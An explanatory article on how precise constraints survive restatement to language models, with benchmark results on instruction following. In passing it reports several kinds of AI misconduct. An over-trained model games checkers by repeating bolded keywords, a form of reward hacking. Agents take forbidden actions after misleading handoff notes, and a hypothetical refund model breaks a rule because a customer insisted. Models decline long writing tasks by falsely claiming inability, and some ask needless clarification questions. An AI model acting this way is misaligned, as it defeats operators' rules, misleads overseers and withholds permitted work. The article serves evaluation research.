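# How well precise constraints survive when they are restated as instructions to a language model

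## What a constraint is and where its meaning can be lost

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer questions and draft documents, and when software connects it to other systems, it can also take actions such as issuing a refund, sending an email or changing a file. People steer these models mostly by writing to them in ordinary language, and much of what they need to write is exact, such as a word limit or a spending cap with an exception. Often several people and models restate a requirement before it reaches the model that must follow it. A manager words the policy, an engineer shortens it to fit the model's instructions, and a second model may summarise the instructions for a third. Experiments can measure how much of the requirement survives, but they only make sense if we first know which parts of its meaning could be lost.

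### Constraints and equivalent wordings

A constraint is a requirement that sorts every possible output or action into allowed and not allowed. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a function V(y), which equals 1 if the output y passes and 0 if it fails. For "exactly eight words", V(y) is 1 when all the visible text in the answer, including headings, totals eight words. "Be brief" is not a constraint in this sense, because some answers can't be clearly classed as passing or failing.

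Two wordings are equivalent when they allow the same outputs or actions. "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" are equivalent, although one is a command and the other a prohibition. A restatement is any new wording of a constraint, and it is faithful if it is equivalent to the original.

Take a shop that uses a model to handle customer service and gives it this rule: "Refunds up to $200 need no approval, except on gift cards." Strictly, the sentence only picks out some refunds that need no approval, and it leaves the reader to infer that all the others do. Granted that inference, the test is:

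allowed = approved, or (amount ≤ $200 and not a gift card)

The table applies five wordings to refunds that nobody has approved. The top row is the original.

| Wording | $150, shoes | $200, shoes | $250, shoes | $50, gift card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $200 need no approval, except on gift cards. | allowed | allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| Get approval for any refund above $200 and for every refund on a gift card. | allowed | allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
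| Small refunds need no approval, except on gift cards. | unclear | unclear | unclear | not allowed |
| Refunds under $200 need no approval, except on gift cards. | allowed | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| Refunds up to $200 need no approval. | allowed | allowed | not allowed | allowed |

The second wording is structured differently from the original but keeps its full meaning. "Under $200" looks almost identical to the original, but it puts a refund of exactly $200 on the other side of the limit. Testing it on refunds of $50, $150 and $300 would not reveal the change. This error makes the rule too strict, which takes up a manager's time. Dropping the exception makes the rule too lenient, so money can be paid out when it shouldn't be. "Small refunds" no longer constrains anything except gift cards, because it gives no limit to test an amount against.

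*Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), a study of how rewording a problem affects a model's success at it, rules out these same failures. It requires a legitimate rewrite to keep the quantities and relations, and not to drop, weaken, add or replace any operative constraint. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction when they build test prompts in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They keep the old check when a request for a blog post of "at least 400 words" becomes one that "should be at least 400 words long", but write a new check when it becomes "around 450 words".

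### Loss that lies in the language

The verdict on "under $200" depends on everyone taking "under" to exclude the number, but people read such words differently. Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015), in *Natural language of uncertainty*, asked workers on an online task marketplace for the smallest and largest values that various phrases could mean. For "above" and "over", 42% of the answers started higher than the stated number, so that "above 6.3" left out 6.3 itself, and the rest included it. "Below" showed roughly the mirror image, while "at most" and "no more than" nearly always included the number. The respondents were interpreting statements of fact rather than rules, and a person who has to type a minimum for "above 6.3 pounds" has no obvious figure to type except 6.3. The real disagreement is therefore probably smaller than the 42% figure suggests, but still enough to make a boundary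 case unsafe.

"About" sets no boundary. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) treats "around" as conveying a probability distribution over values rather than a fixed interval. This vagueness can be useful in a report. In an example from *Explaining vague language* (2024), a speaker can rule out that nobody came to an event, or that 80 people did, and their best guess is 40. "Around 40" gives the listener more information than any "between" statement the speaker could honestly make. A limit can't benefit from vagueness in this way, because someone eventually has to decide whether a particular case is over it.

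"Up to" is clear enough on paper, but readers often drop it when they restate a claim. Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, a study for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed shoppers an advertisement promising savings of "up to 47%", took it away and asked what it had claimed. Of the 114 people who saw that version, 45.6% answered "47%" and only 26.3% kept the "up to". An advertisement seen once in a shopping mall is very different from a written policy, but the result shows that restatement can lose a constraint even when no model is involved. "Or" can be ambiguous in the original wording, since "refund to the card or as store credit" may or may not permit half of each.

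Even "on gift cards" can mean refunds for gift cards that a customer bought, as the table assumed, or refunds paid out onto gift cards. The rule also doesn't settle whether a $300 refund may be split into two of $150. People tend to notice gaps like these only when they have to apply a rule mechanically. In an experiment described on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, 52 programmers separately wrote code to issue speeding tickets from the recorded speeds of a car on an hour-long commute. According to Robohub, which covered the researchers' conference talk, turning even a seemingly simple rule like a speed limit into code required considerations that nobody had expected.

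### How a model receives a rule

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, so a limit on words concerns a unit it does not directly handle. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate token, and software then samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce an answer that satisfies a constraint on one run and violates it on the next, so experimenters repeat their prompts and report a compliance rate, the share of outputs that satisfy the constraint.

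The system prompt contains standing instructions that an application's operator places before the user's messages. The shop's refund rule would normally go there. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. When a conversation nears this limit, software may replace the older part with a summary, and the rule is then lost unless the summary includes it.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem in text before it answers. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to suggest only peer-reviewed journal articles. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke that rule in 74.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 66.0%, mostly by naming conference papers. With reasoning, the rates fell to 13.2% and 26.0%, though the mix of other errors changed too. A compliance rate is therefore hard to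 interpret without the settings used. Zhan and colleagues, for example, used no system prompt, capped answers at 120 tokens, set the temperature to 0.2 for nine of their thirteen models and ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning effort at "none".

The words of the rule only shift the probabilities of the tokens that come after them. The model does not store the rule as a test, so nothing blocks an answer that breaks it unless someone builds a check outside the model.

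### Four places of loss

Suppose the shop's log shows an unapproved $50 refund on a gift card. Someone who has only the log cannot tell what went wrong, because at least four different sequences of events could have produced that entry.

The person who set up the system may have typed the version without the exception. In that case the model followed its instructions, and the exception was lost when the writer restated the policy. This kind of loss is the easiest to find, because it only requires comparing the instructions with the policy, without running the model. The model is also unlikely to report it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) on tasks with missing details, found that unclear constraints weakened compliance and that the agents seldom asked for clarification.

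Meaning can also be lost when the original instructions are complete but another model restates them before they reach the model that acts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this with simulated office tasks. In their leading example, a reviewing model notes that a document may not leave the company because a security approval is missing. The handoff note mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next model asks to send the document. In a replay of 64 handoff notes, most of which had lost the prohibition in this way, the acting models chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the full description of the obstacle was restored, they never did.

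An observer has to read the note itself to find this loss, because good behaviour at the end can hide it. Sun and colleagues also left the notes unchanged and only told the acting model to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes were still defective and could mislead the next model that received them without that reminder. Content can also shift without pressure or bad framing. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translated texts into another language and back, and found that some distortion was unavoidable, though a controlled temperature and a restrictive prompt reduced it.

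In the third history, the model received the whole rule but misinterpreted it, perhaps taking "on gift cards" to mean refunds paid out onto gift cards. Such errors should look systematic. The model handles shoes correctly, repeatedly gets gift-card purchases wrong, and gives the same mistaken account when asked what the rule requires. In the fourth, the model describes the rule correctly, including the exception, but issues the refund anyway. It may never have looked up what the customer bought, or it may have issued the refund because the customer insisted. These failures of execution are more likely to appear in some runs and not others.

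A model both reads an instruction and carries it out, and it is often impossible to tell from the outputs alone which step failed. Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether certain instructions required exactly N words. All five said that both "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" did. Across eleven models, compliance was 49.2% with the first wording and 36.9% with the second. Because the wordings are equivalent and all five readers understood them the same way, neither a bad restatement nor ambiguous English is likely to explain the gap. The loss occurs in the models, but the number of failures does not show whether they misread the second wording or understood it and were worse at following it.

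### Explaining a rule and breaking it

The usual way to separate knowing a rule from following it is to ask the model what the rule is in a side branch of the conversation, then check whether it follows the rule in the main one. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) applies this method to seven models that drafted research proposals under fixed requirements while a simulated user kept asking for more novelty and more components. The models repeated the requirements with 97.3% accuracy, but the share of these runs in which a model repeated them correctly and still departed from at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

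Those percentages come from grading by another model, Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.4 as grader, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 classified about nine in ten of the departures as stretching a requirement rather than flatly violating it, although human raters found more violations than it did. The requirements were also still in the context window, so a model could repeat them by copying, and the probe therefore doesn't establish that the model had understood the rule, only that the rule hadn't disappeared.

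In *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents watched a video of someone performing a task under an arbitrary rule, answered a multiple-choice question about the rule, and then had to do a task under it. GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, answered 97.3% of the questions correctly for computer tasks and 98.0% for tasks with a simulated robot arm, but it succeeded on only 57.7% of the computer runs and 19.6% of the robot runs. Much of that gap must come from the difficulty of the tasks themselves, especially with the robot, where an agent can know which block goes on top and still fail to place it.

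A model can explain a rule and still break it because explaining and obeying require different things. To explain a rule, the model writes a few sentences that closely resemble text already in its context. To obey it, the model has to notice that the rule applies, establish the facts, do any counting or comparing, and keep to the result even when the rest of the conversation favors a different response. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes Claude 4.7 Opus working on a text whose word counts had to form a palindrome. The model understood the pattern, drafted, counted and revised, but was still one word off on two of three pairs. Models that found a mechanical shortcut did better because they no longer had to count.

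*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that reliable execution is impossible, because explanation and execution run along separate pathways in these models and next-token prediction gives explanation no means of guiding execution. The gap between the two is real, but it varies more than a fixed architectural barrier should. Reasoning text reduced GPT-5.2's violations of the journal rule from 74.8% to 13.2%, and in Kruthof's experiment models of the same general design differed more than tenfold under a single grader.

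Small models can also fail earlier. Before each answer in *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to list which of a user's changing requirements were in force. Its lists matched the true state 0.3% of the time because it left out some requirements and invented others from the content of the task. Writing the list first also made its compliance worse. Without that step, it followed 79% of the active requirements, so it was following many that it could not reliably list.

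## Writing a check and reading benchmark scores

Checking whether a model obeyed a rule requires a test that gives the same result no matter who runs it. A checker is a program that performs such a test by reading an output and returning pass or fail. The code is often only a few lines long, but whoever writes it has to make decisions that the wording of the rule left open.

### Decisions that come before the code

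Suppose the shop limits refund notices to ten words, and the model sends this sentence under the heading "Refund status":

*Your 20-dollar refund & store credit arrive within five working days.*

Splitting the sentence at its spaces gives 11 words, because "&" counts as one. Ignoring symbols gives 10. Treating "20-dollar" as two words adds one, and counting the heading adds two. Depending on these choices, the notice has 10 to 14 words, and only one combination lets it pass.

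Such questions are best settled in the instruction itself, so that the model and the checker use the same definition. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, which introduced IFEval, a benchmark whose approach many later ones followed. IFEval has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. One type asks for a certain number of paragraphs separated by a divider of three asterisks. Another specifies two line breaks instead. If a rule omits such details, whoever writes the checker must decide them. In *LexInstructEval* (2025), a benchmark of fine-grained rules about text, a new paragraph begins only after at least two newline characters, so five blocks of text separated by single line breaks count as one paragraph.

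Models also add extra material to their answers. They open with "Sure, here it is:" or put a required closing phrase in bold, and the asterisks around the phrase make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. The strict score tests the answer as it stands. The loose score also tests versions with the asterisks, the first line, or the last line removed, in every combination, and accepts the answer if any version passes. GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. Loose scoring can wrongly pass an answer, since deleting the first line can bring an overlong answer under its limit. If the shop sends the model's text straight to customers, the strict score is the relevant one, because customers will see the opener and the stray asterisks.

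The choice between strict and loose scoring can also change the apparent gap between two models. On *LexInstructEval*, loose scoring raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.9% to 59.1% and o3 from 70.2% to 74.2%. This cut o3's lead from 19.3 points to 15.1, so about a fifth of the original lead came from how the models presented their answers.

A check for length also needs a stated tolerance. If the instruction asks for 450 words, an answer of 480 passes a checker that allows 10% either way and fails one that allows 5%. The tolerance is less obvious for a rule that applies to many parts of one answer, such as a limit of 25 words per sentence. In *LexInstructEval*, one sentence over the limit fails the whole rule. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called MOSAIC, whose checkers return a value between 0 and 1 and count 0.5 or higher as a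 pass. All seven models tested scored above 99% on the 25-word rule, possibly in part because of that threshold.

A checker also needs a minimum standard of quality, because an empty reply satisfies "use at most ten words" and "do not mention competitors". *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, gives a score of zero to any response that is incoherent, too repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it satisfies.

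For the refund rule, the checker should read the payment log, because the model may write that it obtained approval when it didn't. It should also count gift-card refunds separately. If 20 of 1,000 unapproved refunds under $200 are on gift cards, a model that always ignores the gift-card exception still complies 98% of the time overall, even though its compliance rate on gift cards is zero. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 707 instructions taken from 50 real agent applications, likewise counts a conditional rule only when its condition holds.

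### Procedure, relation and value

*LexInstructEval* offers a systematic way to write checks on text. It breaks each constraint into a procedure that finds the relevant text or counts something in it, a relation that defines how to compare the result, and a value to compare it with.

| Instruction | Procedure | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second paragraph has exactly three sentences. | take paragraph 2, count its sentences | = | 3 |
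| Every sentence has at most 12 words. | take each sentence, count its words | ≤ | 12 |
| The last sentence ends with "thank you". | take the last sentence | ends with | thank you |

The program starts with the whole answer and narrows it one step at a time. If the last step is a count, the program compares numbers; otherwise, it compares text. The scheme allows "greater than" only after a count and "starts with" only on text, so it rejects requirements that make no sense, such as a sentence greater than 5. Filling in the columns is useful even if you never run the code, because it shows which details an instruction is missing. For example, "Keep paragraphs under 80" can't be checked until its author specifies the unit.

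On a sample of 500 verdicts, the program agreed with human experts only 97% of the time, even though rules of this kind look purely mechanical. The breakdown also shows that, for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, adding a step to the procedure usually lowered accuracy more than adding another simple constraint did. Finding the third word of the second sentence of the last paragraph is harder for them than following several rules about the whole answer.

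### When a model has to judge

No short program can decide whether a notice is polite or whether a claim has evidence behind it. For such constraints, researchers use a model judge, which reads the output and the constraint and gives a verdict. Qi and colleagues use the judge as little as they can. For example, to test whether an abstract has at least 100 words, a model finds the abstract and code counts the words. The result still depends on the model finding the right passage.

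Judges make enough errors to affect results. In MOSAIC, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) raised judging accuracy on expert-scored answers from 88% to 98% by choosing the best judge model for each type of instruction, adjusting the layout of its prompt, and adding scoring explanations with examples. Anyone who writes a judge for a single policy can do the same on a smaller scale by labelling a few dozen outputs by hand, including some borderline ones, and comparing those labels with the judge's.

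### Two accuracy measures

Most prompts contain several constraints, and there are two common ways to combine the verdicts on them. Let c(i,j) be 1 if the response to prompt i satisfies the prompt's j-th constraint and 0 if it doesn't, let n(i) be the number of constraints in prompt i, and let N be the number of prompts.

Instruction-level accuracy = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i,j) / Σᵢ n(i)

Prompt-level accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ [c(i,1) × c(i,2) × … × c(i,n(i))]

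The product in the second formula is 1 only if the response satisfies every constraint. If a model satisfies the only constraint in one prompt and eight of the nine constraints in another, its instruction-level accuracy is 9/10, or 90%, and its prompt-level accuracy is 1/2, or 50%.

The names vary, and some are misleading. Qi and colleagues call the measures "constraint success rate" and "instruction success rate", and only the second requires every constraint to hold. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses "micro rubric pass rate" and "overall pass rate". Purpura and colleagues use "prompt-level accuracy" for the average share of constraints that each response satisfies, which would be 94% in the example above. Someone who mistook that for the all-or-nothing figure would think the model far more dependable than it is.

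The gap between the two measures grows quickly with the number of constraints. If a model satisfies each of ten independent constraints 95% of the time, it satisfies all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty constraints, the figure is 36%. To satisfy all ten 95% of the time, it would have to satisfy each one about 99.5% of the time.

A judge's errors compound across items in the same way. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of satisfied items, each independently, a perfect response to a twenty-item checklist passes only 67% of the time. Some apparent failures to follow instructions on long checklists may therefore be judging errors, though a judge that is too lenient raises the score.

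### What the data show about independence

The 60% figure assumes that the constraints fail independently of one another. The model would satisfy all ten constraints 95% of the time if the failures always fell on the same responses, and 50% of the time if no two failures fell on the same response.

On IFEval, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of individual instructions, and prompts had 1.54 instructions on average. If failures were independent, GPT-4 would satisfy every instruction in about 76% of prompts, close to the measured 76.9%. But with so few instructions per prompt, almost any pattern of failures would give a similar number.

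AgentIF is a harder test because its instructions average 11.9 constraints. The reasoning model o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of the constraints. If failures were independent, it would have fully satisfied about 0.2% of the instructions, but it fully satisfied 26.9%. Some of the difference arises because the number of constraints varies. An instruction with only three would pass 21% of the time even under independence, and rules whose conditions don't hold aren't counted. The rest probably comes from failures clustering in difficult instructions. Either way, multiplying the average compliance rate by itself for each constraint predicts performance on a real system prompt poorly, and it is better to measure how often the model satisfies every constraint at once.

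Purpura and colleagues examined how pairs of constraints depend on each other. They gave models 4,000 writing prompts, each with 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. Some pairs were negatively correlated. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral were less likely to reach a target for easy reading when they also had to use given keywords (−0.28 and −0.32), which makes sense if the keywords are long. For Qwen3 8B, putting a marker at the start conflicted with answering in JSON, a data format with its own fixed opening (−0.53). The strongest positive correlation, 0.87 between a clear purpose and unambiguous language in DeepSeek-R1 8B, deserves less weight. That model satisfied both constraints in more than 99.8% of cases, so the correlation must depend on two or three failures.

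Results fluctuated without a clear trend between 7 and 15 constraints, and nearly all models got worse beyond 15. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on later ones. The advantage for early constraints could simply reflect list length, because every prompt has a first constraint but only the longest have a twentieth. The same bias would lower scores on later constraints, so the evidence that some models do better on them is more convincing. These results don't support general advice about where to put the most important rule.

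A model's overall score is a poor guide to whether it will follow a specific rule, because averaging over constraint types hides even larger differences. When told to organise the body into lists using only dashes, Llama 3.3 70B complied 98.6% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66.3% and DeepSeek-R1 8B 7.0%.

### Practised and unpractised constraints

IFEval became so popular that developers began training models on its kinds of instruction, and by 2025 models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether this skill carried over to other constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong on IFEval, scored below 50% on IFBench.

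That gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues also chose constraints for their difficulty. Their training experiments are better evidence. They used reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers, checkers score them, and training makes the passing answers more likely. Adding more of IFEval's own constraint types to the training set improved IFEval scores but affected IFBench much less. Even within a single constraint type, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included 1 to 20 removed the disadvantage. A model's success with "at most 30 sentences" is thus weaker evidence about "at most 5" than one might expect. Dong and colleagues examine a similar concern about wording in IFEval++, a version of IFEval with altered prompts.

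Some of the skill did transfer. Training a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One over-trained model received a word problem about the most profitable price for potted flowers, with requirements for length, highlighting and certain keywords. It printed the keywords in bold over and over.

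This is reward hacking, in which the model learns to satisfy the checker at the expense of the purpose behind it. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for general quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30%. At least with this recipe, recovering general quality meant losing most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* compares a newer method, CALIF, with ordinary training on checkers. In 1,500 paired comparisons of answers to IFBench prompts, CALIF won 1,065, tied 213 and lost 222. When a model trained on similar checkers has a high pass rate, the quality of its answers therefore needs a separate check.

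### Rules that oppose a habit

Most of IFEval's instructions are compatible with how a model would normally write. *Inverse IFEval* collects 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that ask for the opposite of what training usually rewards. Some ask for code without comments, advice without lists or paragraph breaks, or deliberately wrong answers, and others are faulty questions.

The best overall score in English was 75.7%, from o3 at high reasoning effort, but the ranking depends heavily on the type of instruction. Claude 4 Opus with reasoning scored 90.3% when it had to answer wrongly on purpose and 29.6% when the question was faulty. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.6% and 65.9% on the same two types. Zhang and colleagues attribute failures to inertia from training on conventional examples. That explanation fits the formatting results, but a model that refuses to state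 a falsehood may also be following honesty training that its developer intended.

Reasoning helped on average. In English, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% and the version without reasoning scored 40.3%. On faulty questions, however, the reasoning version scored 5.9% and the other 34.8%, and the Chinese results showed the same pattern. More reasoning seems to help a model suppress a habit once it has identified the instruction, but it can also lead the model to put more effort into answering a question it should have rejected.

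The most useful cases to test are those where the model wouldn't follow the rule without being told. If it would have done so anyway, compliance will be excellent, but the rate doesn't show how much the rule changed the output. Asking for the same output without the rule gives a baseline.

### Rules that oppose each other

Sometimes no output can satisfy every constraint, as when an email must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. These conflicts arise when several people edit a prompt, and a checker will record a failure whatever the model does.

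*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues) added conflicting requirements to 100 detailed writing instructions. When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%. F1 penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. The models were then given the instructions to carry out. With one or two conflicts, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the text without mentioning any problem 96% of the time and GPT-4o 97.5%, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out the conflict in 45% of cases. With five or six conflicts, Claude did so in nearly all cases.

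Telling a model to look for conflicts and ask about them changes this, but it also leads to needless questions. With such a prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of instructions that contained one conflict and 40% of those that contained none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked about 82% and 28%, respectively. Both models would interrupt users too often for most purposes. It is better to ask the model to look for conflicts once, while writing the prompt, when a false alarm takes only a minute to read.

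If nobody catches the conflict, the model tends to follow the later requirement. GPT-4o satisfied the original constraints 87% of the time when nothing conflicted with them, 65% when a conflicting constraint came before them, and 44% when it came after them. An exception added to the end of a long prompt may therefore override more than its author intended, while the older rule it contradicts still takes effect in some runs.

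### Entangled constraints and current scores

The requirements in ordinary work often depend on each other. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such work, with 1,645 conversations in which experts wrote both the prompts and the criteria. A response had to meet every criterion to pass. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 86.9% on single requests, 73.9% on requests that depended on earlier conversation and 72.8% on rules in a system prompt. The system-prompt cases average 9.8 criteria, compared with 7.4 for single requests, so their lower score is partly due to having more criteria to meet. The conversation cases average only 6.1, so the number of criteria can't explain why they were harder than single requests. All three scores understate everyday performance, because the experts kept only prompts on which some model had already failed.

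Surge AI, which supplied the prompts for AdvancedIF, has since released a harder benchmark, ComplexConstraints. It has 75 tasks and 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per task. In one task, the model must schedule the staff of an Indian restaurant under 18 requirements, including language needs, religious restrictions on preparing pork and extra cover when new employees are training. A mistake spreads, because moving one person to another shift can break requirements that the schedule had already met. One of the company's examples of a conditional rule is much like the shop's: a customer gets an automatic refund if the balance is below a threshold, unless the fraud score is too high.

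Surge AI reports that top models score under 40%. This is presumably the share of tasks in which every criterion passes, because the small model Qwen3-4B satisfied 57.9% of individual criteria on similar tasks even before extra training. Surge AI reports that training on 1,000 companion examples it made raised Qwen3-4B's figure to 73.4%, with gains on AdvancedIF as well. The company sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in the benchmark looking hard and in its data looking like the remedy. Others can check how hard the benchmark is because the tasks are openly released. With 75 tasks, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank models with similar scores.

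| Benchmark | What counts as success | Reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | every instruction, or each one separately | frontier models above 80% |
| IFBench | checkable constraints of unfamiliar types | GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet below 50% |
| LexInstructEval | strict check of fine-grained text rules | o3, 70.2% |
| AgentIF | every constraint in a long agent instruction | QwQ-32B, 27.2% |
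| AdvancedIF | every criterion | GPT-5, 77.9%; Gemini 3 Pro, 74.7% |
| Inverse IFEval, English | judge's score on counterintuitive instructions | o3, 75.7%; GPT-5, 73.7% |
| ComplexConstraints | criteria for entangled tasks | top models under 40% |

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. IFEval is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. Surge AI considers the kinds of constraint in AdvancedIF largely mastered too, although it says so while introducing a successor, and GPT-5 still failed more than a fifth of the prompts. IFBench has lasted longer. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, kept IFBench in its overall index when it replaced three other benchmarks, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The company later shifted the index toward tasks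 for agents, but IFBench remains in its *All evaluations*.

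## Stating numeric limits

When a limit is reworded, the number usually stays the same, but the relation to it, such as "at most" or "around", changes more easily. Models also handle some of these relations much better than others.

### Exact number, maximum, minimum or range

If the shop wants refund notices of roughly 100 words, it can ask for exactly 100, at most 100, at least 100, or a range such as 80 to 100. The choice depends on what the limit is for.

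An exact number makes sense when the text has to fit a fixed structure, such as a form with three reasons for a refund. For running text it is strict, because only one length is acceptable. A maximum suits a hard limit, such as the size of a text message, but it allows any shorter length, including a notice so short that it leaves out the refund amount. A minimum helps prevent thin answers but encourages padding. A range limits both problems, and a range of 80 to 100 words still allows 21 different lengths.

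Clumsy wording also seems to reduce compliance less when the limit is a range. Zhan and colleagues found that phrasing a requirement negatively hurt compliance with exact counts more than compliance with a range of 8 to 12 words, for which the effect was small and may have been zero.

### Boundary words on one number

The table applies some common wordings to notices of five lengths.

| Wording | 79 words | 80 words | 99 words | 100 words | 101 words |
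|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 words | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | not allowed |
| Under 100 words | allowed | allowed | allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| Between 80 and 100 words | not allowed | unclear | allowed | unclear | not allowed |
| Around 100 words | unclear | unclear | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| At least 80 and at most 100 words | not allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | not allowed |

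A maximum turns into a target if a restatement drops "up to", as many of the shoppers in the window advertisement study did. Most people would probably include both ends of "between 80 and 100", but "at least 80 and at most 100" makes this explicit. The instruction should state the range that the checker accepts, such as "at least 90 and at most 110 words", instead of using "around".

"At most" is a better choice than "under" because readers differ over whether "under" includes the number, but replacing one with the other preserves the limit only if the writer knows the smallest unit. "Under 100 words" means at most 99 words, but "under $100" means at most $99.99. For a continuous quantity such as time, "under" has no exact "at most" equivalent because there is no largest value below the limit.

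### Short and very long texts

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of these relations. It has 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, covering question answering, summarising, reasoning and creative writing. Each task is combined with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three relations ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested 26 models on the resulting 10,800 prompts, running reasoning models at medium effort where they had such a setting.

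The score depends on the relative error d, which is the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. For "equal to":

score = 100 × e^(5d) if the text is too short, and 100 × e^(−2d) otherwise

A text that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82. The penalty for being too long is lighter because a user can delete extra text more easily than write what is missing. Any text within an "at most" limit scores 100, as does any text that meets an "at least" minimum.

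These scores measure closeness, so they are a poor guide to how often a model complied. A model that exceeded every maximum by 5% would never comply, yet it would score 90. For "at most", 19 of the 26 models scored above 90, but this doesn't show that they kept the limit nine times in ten. For "equal to", 23 models scored below 60, the score a model would get if all its texts were 10% too short or about 26% too long. The best model, o3-mini, averaged 75.4.

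| Model | Equal to 16 | Equal to 8,192 | At most 16 | At most 8,192 | At least 16 | At least 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 16.7 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 39.4 | 97.1 | 100 | 100 | 65.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 58.0 | 36.1 | 84.7 | 99.6 | 100 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 100 | 99.7 | 1.9 |

Some of the perfect scores don't show that a model can follow a limit, because it would have met the limit anyway. When GPT-4o had to write at least 8,192 words, it fell short by 83% on average, writing about 1,400, so it would have stayed under a maximum of 8,192 without being given one. Similarly, most answers are longer than a minimum of 16 words anyway. The informative results come from limits that require a length the model would not have chosen, which are short maximums, long minimums and exact numbers.

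When asked for 8,192 words, models stopped early or declined the task in more than 10% of outputs on average, sometimes claiming wrongly that they couldn't write so much. In a separate test with short, medium and long inputs, 21 of the 26 models followed length instructions less well as the input grew. A limit that works on a short customer email may therefore work less well when the model summarises a long complaint file.

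### Newer models

The models in LIFEBench date from 2025 or earlier. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version on newer models, with limits set in tokens (32 to 1,024) instead of words. On exact lengths, GPT-5.4 scored 37.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.5, both without reasoning. On maximums they scored 65.4 and 51.5, and on minimums 98.9 and 100. The models mostly wrote too much in this test. These scores aren't comparable with the original LIFEBench scores. They probably understate how well the same models would keep a word limit, because people rarely ask for a number of tokens.

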